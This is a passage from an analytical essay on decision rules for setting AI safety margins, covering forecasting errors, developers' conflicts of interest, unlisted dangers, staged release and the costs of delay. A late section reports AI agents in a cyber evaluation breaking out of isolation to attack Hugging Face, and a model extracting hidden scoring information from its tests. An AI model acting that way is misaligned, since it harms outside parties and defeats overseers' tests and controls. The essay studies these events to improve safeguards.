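Asking several people also reveals uncertainty that one person's forecast leaves out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of AI experts, found that each expert's own uncertainty accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. If the same were true of capability gaps, one typical expert's distribution would have half the variance it should, so a developer using it would underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of √2. In the quantile formula for the margin, with a shortfall 99 times as bad as an excess, correcting the standard deviation from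 8 points to 11.3 would widen the margin from 28.6 points to 36.3.

People who work closely with the measurements have also underestimated progress. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest 50 per cent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance of staying below 40. By 5 March METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five in January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

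Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research have missed in a similar way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had increased about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which collective forecasts mostly matched how often events occurred. But forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and a safety margin is likely to depend on consequential questions with little history.

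A developer also needs to forecast how much a wider margin would lower the probability of harm, and this kind of forecast, about cause and effect, has been tested less. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a developer about cause and effect. If companies kept wide margins mainly for their most dangerous models, wide margins would be associated with more accidents even though they prevent some.

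### Evidence about harm

In one of the few direct experiments, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The tasks together represented the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the internet-only group. These numbers are too small to show a difference either way.

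The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers pooled these in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI lowers a novice's chances of success by about a quarter, and at the high end it more than doubles them. The trial therefore can't show whether the AI models were harmless or dangerous. It also tested models from mid-2025, so even a precise result would be weak evidence about models released a year later.

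*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) estimates cyberattack risk using nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Each model breaks an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage follows. These estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts give their figures, look at one another's reasoning and revise. The paper also uses language models to simulate experts. Both the human and simulated experts had to judge how an AI with a given score on a cyber benchmark would affect each part of the attack.

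This approach makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can challenge one number without rejecting the whole model. But errors in the inputs multiply, so if four inputs could each be wrong by a factor of two, the final estimate could be wrong by a factor of 16 when all the errors are in the same direction, and typically by a factor of about four when they are unrelated. The simulated experts need particular care, because language models trained on the same published opinions may make the same mistakes.

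Inferring AI's overall effect from its effect on one person or task is also error-prone. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Experts who estimate how much AI helps with one step of an attack can similarly assume, wrongly, that it helps as much with the whole attack.

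### What large errors imply for the decision rule

A developer can respond to errors this large by spreading its probabilities over a wider range of gaps, rather than giving up on probabilities and using a robust rule. The quantile formula will then usually give a wider margin.

The difficulty comes when the evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give each possible probability. Suppose the developer in the example knows only that the probability of a 30-point gap is between 1 and 10 per cent, with the probability of a 5-point gap falling to match. The expected loss depends only on the weighted average of the probabilities it considers possible. If the developer gives equal weight to every value in the range, the average is 5.5 per cent, which is above the switching point of 5 per cent, so it keeps 40 points. If it gives equal weight to every doubling, so that the stretch from 1 to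 2 per cent counts as much as the stretch from 4 to 8, the average is (10 − 1) ÷ ln 10, or about 3.9 per cent, so it keeps 20.

The forecasting record gives no reason to prefer either of the two distributions. This is a good argument for a robust rule, but only because the range includes the switching point. The developer could still keep its probabilities and apply worst-case expected value to the two distributions, and would then act on 5.5 per cent. Testing error would justify dropping probabilities altogether only if the developer could not defend any distribution, or even a range.

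Robust rules can also give poor results when measurements are bad. Maximin bases the decision on the worst case, which is often the case with the least evidence. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is about five and a half years of full-time work, and a developer that applied maximin to the whole interval would have to treat the model as able to complete projects of that length. But the upper end is so high mainly because METR had no data left for several of the most informative long tasks.

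A developer using info-gap theory would have to start from a best guess, which could be 11.3 or 71 hours. To use minimax regret, it would need to list gaps, and someone who had seen only the standard ARC-AGI-3 results might not have listed one of 37 points. Under robust satisficing, the tests also affect whether a margin secures the required outcome. A developer using any of these rules can also miss dangers that nobody has put into the model, which the next section covers.

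### Estimators with a stake in the answer

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to choose risk estimates that favour release. In the example, it can justify a 20-point margin instead of a 40-point one by putting the probability of a 30-point gap at 4 per cent when its own staff believe it is 6 per cent. Over 20 releases, the expected number of such gaps is 0.8 at the lower probability and 1.2 at the higher, so the outcomes would almost never show which estimate was more accurate.

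Scoring the developer's forecasts would do little to encourage honest reporting. Under the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, a forecaster who reports a probability of q receives a penalty of (q − 1)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, reporting q instead raises the expected penalty by (q − p)². Honest reporting therefore minimises the expected penalty, but reporting 4 per cent when the true probability is 6 per cent adds only 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is unlikely to persuade a company to give up months of revenue.

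The developer can also justify a smaller margin by counting less of the harm. If most of the harm falls on other people and the developer counts only 20 of the 100 units, the expected losses with the original probabilities are 3 units for the 10-point margin, 3.4 for 20 points and 8 for 40. It would then keep only 10 points, without having misstated any probability.

A fixed margin is easier to audit. If the developer must stop at 80 points, an official needs to check only the score, the test and the date on which the developer stopped. But the developer can get round this rule as well. Raising the danger threshold from 100 points to 110 would move the stopping point from 80 to 90 while keeping the stated margin at 20. Testing the model with a weaker harness would lower its score. An auditor could at least require safety tests to use a harness as strong as the one used for the company's advertised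 scores.

Thresholds stated in words leave even more room for interpretation, because an outsider can't look up a number to settle whether one has been crossed. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra as saying that, on her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

Companies don't always choose the risk rating that suits them. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, its first public model at that level, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credits the company for saying so. A company's interests can also push its estimates up, because looking advanced helps it sell AI to customers or shares to investors. Outside critics have their own commitments. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the researchers most worried about AI as a small circle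 whose premises remain hotly contested.

Independent testers can check AI companies' own estimates, but they depend on the companies for access. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had published. METR attributes the difference to newer, unreleased models in its data, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic understated its figure. Anthropic then removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of the assessment, which METR concedes, according to Infobae.

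OpenAI had the right to review METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication and could have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Mother Jones contrasts such arrangements with the stricter independence expected of bank examiners.

These conflicts of interest are a reason to have someone other than the developer set the threshold, the test set-up and the margin before the results come in. That person could use any of the rules to choose the margin. An official who accepted the example's original probabilities and losses could calculate the expected losses, arrive at 20 points and require every developer to keep that margin. This requirement would be as easy to check as one based on maximin. However, the official would have to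 revise it when better tests changed the probabilities, and would probably need the developers' data for that.

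## New capabilities and dangers that no one has listed

Some dangers will be missing from a developer's list of states, either because a model has an ability nobody tested for or because someone finds a harmful use for an ability that looked harmless.

A developer can work out the losses from an improbable state, but not from an unlisted one. Suppose the developer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of a 60-point gap. It still knows that such a gap would defeat all three margins in the invented example and add 100 units to the loss from each. It can include that loss in an average or treat it as the worst case. It can do neither for an unlisted state, because nobody can fill in the column of losses. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that such a catch-all state has "a very ill-defined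 consequence".

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts advanced AI with medicine. Regulators who worry that a new drug may damage the liver don't know how often it will, but they know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient. With advanced AI, analysts may know neither what the harm would look like nor how likely it is.

If the developer assumes that the unlisted state could be arbitrarily bad whatever margin it keeps, all three margins have the same worst outcome and maximin cannot rank them. The earlier calculation of worst-case expected value also leaves out the unlisted state, because the developer gave the weight of ε only to distributions over the three listed gaps.

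Hindsight makes unlisted states look easier to handle than they are. Dominitz and Manski discuss a study by the economists Cogley and Sargent, who treated the US Federal Reserve as if it had averaged over three models of the economy from the end of 1959, when economists had not yet developed two of them. Cogley and Sargent gave each of these two a starting probability of 1 per cent. A central banker in 1959 could not have done so, because nobody could have said what the models predicted.

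### When someone notices a new possibility

People can use Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of states they have already listed. If a test rules out one state, the probabilities of the others rise but keep the same ratios to one another. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a similar principle, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for adding a new state to the list. The old probabilities shrink to make room for the new one, and their ratios again stay the same. If the new state gets a probability of q, each old probability p becomes (1 − q) × p.

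Suppose the developer discovers that several copies of its model can divide a task among themselves, which could produce a gap of 35 points. If it gives this state a probability of 4 per cent, the probabilities of the 5-, 15- and 30-point gaps fall from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.864, 0.0768 and 0.0192. The expected loss from the 20-point margin rises from 5 units to 0.96 × 5 + 0.04 × 103, or about 8.9. The 40-point margin covers the new gap, and its expected loss stays at 8 units, so the developer switches to the wider margin. It would switch if the probability of the new gap were anything above about 3.1 per cent.

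Reverse Bayesianism does not determine the 4 per cent. It also assumes that noticing a new possibility provides no evidence about the old ones, which is doubtful here. If copies of the model perform better together and the testers only ran one at a time, the testers may have made other, similar mistakes. The developer should then raise the probability of a 15-point gap relative to a 5-point gap.

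The rule applies only after someone has described the new state. In later work, Karni and Vierø let a person anticipate discoveries they cannot yet imagine by assigning a probability to encountering an unknown consequence and a value to that consequence. An expected-value calculation can then include the unlisted state, but the developer has to base both numbers on general dread or optimism about the unknown.

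### Precaution when surprises are mostly bad

In *Inductive reasoning about unawareness* (2012), the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin show that in standard logical models a person cannot believe that there are possibilities they are unaware of. They argue that experience can still support this belief. Someone whose earlier lists of dangers all turned out to be incomplete has good reason to think the present list is incomplete too, even if they can't say what is missing.

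Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, argue for caution by comparing an option whose consequences people understand well with one that depends heavily on possibilities nobody has considered. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis limited to known risks will make the second option look better than it is. A precautionary rule can correct this bias.

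Grant and Quiggin propose two rules for choosing when surprises are possible. Both require a secure option, meaning one that no surprise can affect. The strong form excludes every plan that is open to bad surprises, while the modified form allows such a plan if it includes a fallback that limits the damage. The decision maker then chooses the remaining plan with the highest expected value. Grant and Quiggin later derive this two-step procedure from axioms in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*.

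Their main example is a project with a hidden hazard that a study would reveal. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the project is worth 8 units after allowing for all known risks, the study uses up 1 unit, and the hidden hazard would do 60 units of damage. Cancelling the project gives 0 units. The table shows the average result that an outside observer who knew about the hazard would calculate for each rule.

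| Rule | Average result if the hazard has a 20 per cent chance | Average result if it has a 5 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only known risks, and go ahead without the study | −4 | 5 |
| Strong form: cancel the project | 0 | 0 |
| Modified form: do the study, and cancel if it finds the hazard | 5.4 | 6.6 |

A developer that considered only known risks would reject the study as a waste of 1 unit, because every possible result leads to the same decision on its list of states. The expected-value method for choosing which tests to run can therefore undervalue open-ended exploration, since it counts only the discoveries the developer has already imagined.

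The strong form avoids the loss of 4 units if the hazard is likely, but gives up 5 units if it is not. It even rules out the study, since the developer might spend 1 unit and then have to cancel. Grant and Quiggin consider this perverse and prefer the modified form in most cases. They prove that the modified form does better on average than the strong form if a bad surprise is less likely than not and the gain without a surprise is larger than the fallback's largest possible loss. In the example, the gain is 7 units after paying for the study and the largest loss is 1, so the modified form would do better even with an 80 per cent chance of a bad surprise.

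In the model, the study always reveals the hazard if there is one, which makes it more reliable than any AI test. A developer that runs more biology tests may get a clean result and learn nothing about a danger unrelated to biology. The developer also cannot check the average results in the table when it makes its decision, because they depend on the probability of a hazard it has not thought of. Grant and Quiggin accept this, and say that people can judge such a rule only by how it has performed in similar cases, or from the position of somebody who knows more.

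They also consider a company that proposes a project and a regulator that decides whether to approve it. The company gets the benefit, and society bears the damage. If the regulator approves projects that nobody has studied, the company has no reason to pay for a study that can only lead to a refusal. If the regulator refuses unstudied projects, the company will pay for the study when approval is valuable enough. In that setting, the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the company, and its main effect may be to make companies look for hazards they would otherwise have no reason to find.

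### Giving an unlisted state a weight

Grant and Quiggin rule options out before any calculation begins, whereas Dominitz and Manski try to bring the unlisted state into the calculation. In standard decision theory, a state is either on the list or off it. Dominitz and Manski instead give each state a weight between 0 and 1, which they call a degree of membership, a term from fuzzy set theory. A climate planner could give a high weight to one climate model, a lower weight to another, and some weight to the possibility that every existing model is wrong. The weights need not add up to one, so the planner can raise one without lowering the rest.

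Giving the unlisted state a weight doesn't help the decision maker compare options without some information about their consequences in that state. Dominitz and Manski therefore assume that the decision maker can put limits on how much better one option would do than another there, even without knowing how either would turn out.

Suppose the developer in the example can choose a staged release, in which it gives the model to a few customers first, watches how they use it, and withdraws it if something goes wrong. This is slow and takes a lot of staff, so it loses 9 units in every listed state. The 20-point margin has an expected loss of 5 units, so staged release is 4 units worse. But the developer believes that staged release would save between 10 and 100 units in the unlisted state.

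If the developer uses its probabilities as the weights of the three listed gaps, Dominitz and Manski's condition has three parts:

- The 20-point margin stays ahead if the weight of the unlisted state times the largest saving is below 4.
- Staged release wins if that weight times the smallest saving is above 4.
- Otherwise there is no verdict, because the answer depends on where the true saving lies between the limits.

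| Weight of the unlisted state | Weight × smallest saving (10) | Weight × largest saving (100) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 20-point margin |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | No verdict |
| 0.5 | 5 | 50 | Staged release |

There is no verdict for any weight between 0.04 and 0.40, a range that probably includes most weights a developer might find reasonable.

Whether staged release wins depends mostly on the limits placed on the saving. If the smallest saving were 50 units instead of 10, staged release would win at any weight above 0.08. If it were zero, staged release could never win outright, whatever weight the developer gave the unlisted state. To defend a lower limit of 10, the developer has to claim that staged release would save at least that much in every surprise the developer cannot describe. That claim would be false for a harm that monitoring failed to detect, or one that the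 first few customers could cause in full. The developer might be able to defend the limit for a narrower class of surprises, such as harms that build up over weeks.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Dominitz and Manski say they measure how firmly a state belongs on the list, not how probable it is. But a developer that chooses by the weighted total makes the same choice as one that divides every weight by their sum and treats the results as probabilities. If the listed weights add up to 1, a weight of 0.5 on the unlisted state is equivalent to a probability of one third, and staged release is strictly the best choice only if that probability is above about 29 per cent. If the developer instead took membership literally and gave all three gaps a full weight of 1, it would in effect be treating a 30-point gap as being as likely as a 5-point gap. Dominitz and Manski concede that people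 may find it difficult to set a weight for the unlisted state, and they plan to study how real decision makers would do it.

They also adapt minimax regret, which always selects an option. The developer multiplies the regret in each state by the state's weight and picks the option with the smallest maximum. If it compares only these two options, staged release has its largest weighted regret when the gap is 5 points, 0.90 × (9 − 3) = 5.4. The 20-point margin has a weighted regret of 0.02 × (103 − 9) = 1.88 when the gap is 30 points, and in the unlisted state it is up to 100 times that state's weight. The developer therefore switches to staged release once the unlisted state's weight exceeds 0.054. At a weight of 0.1, this rule gives an answer and the weighted total does not, but only because the rule considers the largest possible saving from staged release in the unlisted state and ignores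 the smallest.

Staged release also competes with the wider margin. The 40-point margin loses 8 units in every listed state, only 1 fewer than staged release. If the limits on the saving are the same, staged release beats the 40-point margin at any weight above 0.1. A developer already willing to accept 8 units of delay for robustness would need much less persuading to adopt staged release than one that had settled on the 20-point margin.

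### Surprises that turn out well

People may also discover that a model can do something valuable that nobody expected, and a cautious release would delay the discovery. Grant and Quiggin acknowledge that surprises can be favourable, but their argument for caution requires bad surprises to outweigh good ones. The inductive step doesn't establish this, because a history of bad surprises is a reason to expect more of them but doesn't show how they compare with the good ones, which people may not have recorded as carefully.

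In Dominitz and Manski's framework, the limits on the saving from staged release change if the unlisted state could bring an unexpected benefit. If delaying that benefit could lose 10 units, the saving would range from −10 to 100. No weight on the unlisted state would then guarantee that staged release has the better weighted total, although weighted minimax regret would still favour it at weights above 0.054.

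One reply is that caution affects good and bad surprises unequally. After a good surprise, the developer can extend access to everyone a few months later and lose only the benefits missed during the delay, whereas the harm from a bad one may be impossible to undo. Suppose that staged release saves 100 units in a bad surprise and loses 10 in a good one, and that the unlisted state has a weight of 0.1. Staged release is then better on average if at least 46 per cent of surprises are bad, so it can be worthwhile even when good surprises are slightly more common. If it instead lost 100 units in a good surprise, at least 70 per cent of surprises would have to be bad.

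This reply is persuasive for benefits that can wait, but weaker for urgent ones, such as a treatment for people who are already dying. It also relies on a rough estimate of how often surprises are bad. A developer could get some evidence about this by reviewing its past releases and recording every unexpected use, good or bad, discovered within a year of release. That record would still provide little evidence about the rare surprises that matter most.

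### Why a wider margin may not help

A developer that stops at 60 points on a test of biological knowledge has allowed only for a 40-point error in that test. Neither this margin nor the 20-point one was designed to prevent a different danger, such as copies of the model coordinating in ways nobody planned.

A wider margin can still help by accident if it makes the developer release an earlier and generally weaker model, which may also be less capable of the unlisted harm. It won't help if the developer responds to the score by adding safeguards for biology alone, as companies often do, because the model is then just as capable of everything else.

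Monitoring, staged access and the ability to withdraw a model don't require anyone to describe the danger in advance. Someone watching how customers use a model may notice an unexpected pattern. How much harm these measures prevent depends on how the harm develops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fully released model would do 1 unit of harm a day for 100 days before anyone noticed. If the developer first gave access to 5 per cent of users and spotted the problem after ten days, the harm would be 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 units instead of 100. But if one user could do all 100 units of harm in an afternoon, limiting access would help only if that user was not among the first 5 per cent, and a determined attacker would try to get early access.

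Withdrawal also has limits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, examine a hypothetical robotics company that uses an AI agent to write code for its products. They raise three timing problems for a company that relies on taking the agent down. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it, the agent's capability may grow in the meantime, and taking down the agent would not remove any of its code already in products that customers have bought.

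A developer that relies on staged release therefore has to decide in advance who can order a withdrawal, what evidence they need and how quickly they can act. It also has to keep the model on its own servers. These conditions determine whether a lower limit of 10 units on the saving is realistic. The developer can test some of them by withdrawing a model for practice and measuring how long this takes.

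A developer could keep the 20-point margin for the capabilities it measures and also release the model in stages to protect against the ones it doesn't. Doing both would cause more delay than either measure alone.

### Writing scenarios and estimating losses

A developer can also try to identify dangers that no one has listed yet. Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call dark speculation, in which one group invents detailed catastrophes and another estimates how likely and how harmful each would be. They take the idea from the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios, a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, specifies the street corner, time of day and wind direction so that insurers can work out which of their policies would pay.

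For AI, an agency or institute would write a scenario as a chain of events, with named actors and the choice each makes at every step. It would then ask underwriters, who set the terms of insurance, for the scenario's expected frequency and expected loss. It would add these to its running estimate of total risk, publish the results and start on the next scenario.

Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined and those that "God alone knows". In their model, events can move only from unknown to imagined and from imagined to observed. Each round of writing moves one event out of the unknown group. Catastrophes of type k arrive at random at an average rate of λ_k a year and do an average loss of ξ_k, so their expected yearly loss is λ_k × ξ_k. The total for all observed and imagined types is

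expected yearly loss = Σ λ_k × ξ_k.

For example, if the underwriters expect an event once in 50 years with an average loss of 1,000 units, the scenario adds 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 units a year to the estimate. An analyst who never writes scenarios has a probability π of thinking of the event anyway. If π is 0.3, this analyst's estimate is lower by an average of 0.7 × 20 = 14 units a year. The analyst also underestimates how much losses can vary.

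The mathematics supports the procedure less than it first appears to. Carpenter and colleagues measure the unimaginative analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not against the true risk. They therefore prove that people who ignore imagined events get lower totals than people who include them, which follows almost directly from the set-up. Whether the higher totals are more accurate depends on the underwriters' estimates, which they can't check against observed cases. In one version of the model, Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses but assume that they average zero. If underwriters consistently overestimated vivid disasters, the errors would add up instead.

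Carpenter and colleagues have different people write the stories and estimate their frequency, partly because a writer whose job is to produce alarming stories may come to find one likely after spending weeks on it. Underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a frequency close to zero. The separation doesn't help if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers. The process could then raise the estimated risk enough for a regulator to ban or delay a technology for no good reason.

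Detailed scenarios can be useful even when their probability estimates are poor. If a scenario shows that a catastrophe depends on a particular step, people can look for ways to block that step. In one scenario, Carpenter and colleagues describe a terrorist who uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent, and they suggest that a warning from the system could lead security agencies to check laboratories that hold the materials. A developer could likewise use a scenario to decide what to monitor for, without settling how likely it is.

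The agency should write another scenario as long as the expected benefit is greater than the cost of writing and underwriting it. It may learn less from each additional scenario of the same type, but new technology can add new types, so the work may never be finished. Carpenter and colleagues have not tried the procedure on AI, and they say that carrying it out is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

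They name several other weaknesses. In the model, catastrophes arrive independently, although a newly discovered security flaw could set off a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid could spread to financial markets. Scenario writers tend to imagine variations on what they already know. Malicious people could learn from published scenarios, and an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the behaviour its overseers had prepared for. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce these dangers but make it harder for companies to learn from each other. Analysts who have worked through dozens of scenarios may also underestimate what remains unknown. A developer that used this method would still need to give some weight to the unlisted state.

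### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR investigated and found that many of the agents had worked together, although the evaluation was supposed to keep them isolated.

Agents cooperated to attack an outside company during a test of how dangerous they were. Developers had already listed most of the elements of this event. OpenAI had danger thresholds for cyberattacks, companies had named escape from human oversight as a danger in 2024, and METR had reported in June that a model was extracting hidden information about how its tests would be scored. It is less clear whether anyone had foreseen these elements occurring together.

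Whether anyone foresaw the incident depends on how much detail a prediction needs. People had foreseen years before that an AI system would hack something, but almost no event is ever foreseen down to the target, the setting and the number of agents. A more useful standard for a developer is whether the description was detailed enough to make someone take a different precaution. A warning that models may be capable of cyberattacks is a reason to test for that ability, while a warning that agents may attack a real company during a test is a reason to check how well the test is sealed off from the internet and who is watching it.

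A wider safety margin applied only to the decision to release a model would probably not have prevented the attack, because the harm happened during testing. Staged release has the same weakness. Stronger isolation, closer monitoring of the agents and a quick way to shut them all down could have helped. A developer could have put these measures in place without predicting this particular attack, as long as it treated testing as a possible source of harm.

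Every developer should now include such an attack in its list of dangers. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Blocking only the routes these agents used would protect a developer well against a repeat, but would add little protection against agents that found another way to cause harm.

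## When caution has catastrophic risks of its own

The invented example has so far treated a wide safety margin as causing some loss but never as dangerous. The 40-point margin loses 8 units in every state, which is why maximin and minimax regret favour it, as does worst-case expected value when there is a little doubt about the probabilities. But holding a model back can also do great harm. People may miss out on benefits such as new medicines, or a less careful developer may take the lead.

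In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He adds that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Delay could lead to deaths even if his forecast is wrong. If a model would speed up a treatment that saves 100,000 people a year (an invented figure), a six-month delay would mean 50,000 more deaths.

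### A fourth state

We can add to the example a state in which the capability gap is only 5 points, but the delay from the 40-point margin lets a less careful rival take the lead. In this state, the 40-point margin has an added loss of 100 units, and the other margins have no added loss.

| Safety margin | Gap of 5, no effect on rival | Gap of 15 | Gap of 30 | Gap of 5, rival takes the lead | Largest loss | Largest regret |
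|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 | 101 | 101 | 1 | 101 | 98 |
| 20 points | 3 | 3 | 103 | 3 | 103 | 95 |
| 40 points | 8 | 8 | 8 | 108 | 108 | 107 |

Under maximin, the developer now keeps the narrowest margin instead of the widest. Every margin can end in a catastrophe of the same size, so the choice depends on the small differences in delay. Under minimax regret, the developer keeps the 20-point margin. Both results depend on the size of the new loss. If the rival's lead added 90 units instead of 100, the largest loss from the 40-point margin would be 98, and maximin would favour that margin again. Minimax regret would favour the 40-point margin if the rival's lead added less than 88.

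Doubt about the probabilities no longer favours the widest margin either. If the developer's best guess gives the rival state zero probability, and the developer puts a weight of ε on an arbitrary distribution, the worst expected loss is 5 + 98ε for the 20-point margin and 8 + 100ε for the 40-point margin. The 20-point margin is therefore better for every ε, whereas with three states the developer switched to 40 points when ε reached about 3.1 per cent. A robust satisficer that accepts an expected loss of up to 10 units also keeps the 20-point margin, which now stays within that limit for ε up to 5.1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the 40-point margin.

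A robust rule therefore favours wide margins only when a wide margin would prevent the worst states on the list.

The expected-value rule depends on p, the probability of a 30-point gap, and r, the probability that the wide margin lets the rival lead. An increase in either lowers the probability of a harmless 5-point gap by the same amount. The expected loss is 3 + 100p for the 20-point margin and 8 + 100r for the 40-point margin, so the developer should widen its margin when p is more than 5 percentage points above r. At the original p of 2 per cent, it should keep the 20-point margin whatever r is. If p is 10 per cent, it should choose the 40-point margin only if r is below 5 per cent.

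A developer that wants an early release can add a careless rival to its list as easily as a worried colleague can add a 50-point gap. Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible should apply to both. The developer should be able to name the rival, estimate how far behind it is, and explain why it would be less careful. It must also show that the margin affects whether the rival takes the lead, because a rival that would take the lead anyway gives no reason to prefer any margin. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and that China is too far behind to threaten the West's lead. If that is right, a delay by one of these two companies would mainly help the other, and r depends on how careful the other is.

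### Unlikely benefits

The new column could also represent one of Sunstein's "miracles", an unlikely but enormous benefit that only an early release would bring. If the developer counts missing a benefit of 100 units as a loss, the numbers are the same as for the rival. If it counts the benefit as a gain from the narrower margins, the three entries each fall by 100, to −99, −97 and 8.

The expected-value rule and minimax regret give the same answer either way, because the differences between the margins have not changed. Under maximin the answer changes, because the largest losses become 101, 103 and 8, and the developer returns to the 40-point margin. This violates Milnor's condition that adding the same amount to every option in one state should not change the choice. A developer using maximin would have to decide whether a patient who dies for lack of an undiscovered treatment has suffered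 a loss or merely missed a gain, because its margin would depend on the answer.

Few benefits disappear because of a delay, however. A cure that arrives a year late still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards. The developer should count the full 100 units only if the opportunity would be gone for good. Otherwise, it should count only what people lose while they wait.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

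In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the paper's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones describes the risk figure as made up.

Society should use the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk, which is 10 here. In the United States that value is now about 6, because people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. It rises as people become richer, at a rate that depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion that Weitzman calls η.

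With γ = 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10. This takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time is one in three. With γ = 2, society stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent. But if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the ratio is 5, which is below 6, and society should not use the AI at all for any value of γ that Jones tests.

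In a second model, society takes the whole risk at once. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Jones in effect discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, half of it for mortality. Total utility is then

7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + g),

where g is the growth rate. This gives 325 with normal growth of 2 per cent and about 341.7 with growth of 10 per cent, so society should accept a risk of up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise the total only to 350.

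| γ | Growth of 10 per cent | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10 per cent and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent |

When γ is 2 or 3, medical progress changes the acceptable risk far more than wealth does. Extra consumption soon adds little to people's lives, but longer lives are measured in the same units as the lives that extinction would take. Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth, but can raise it above 90 per cent if AI halves mortality, because all later generations would live longer too.

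Jones does not offer these figures as a policy. He leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower, and he treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and would set lower limits on the risk.

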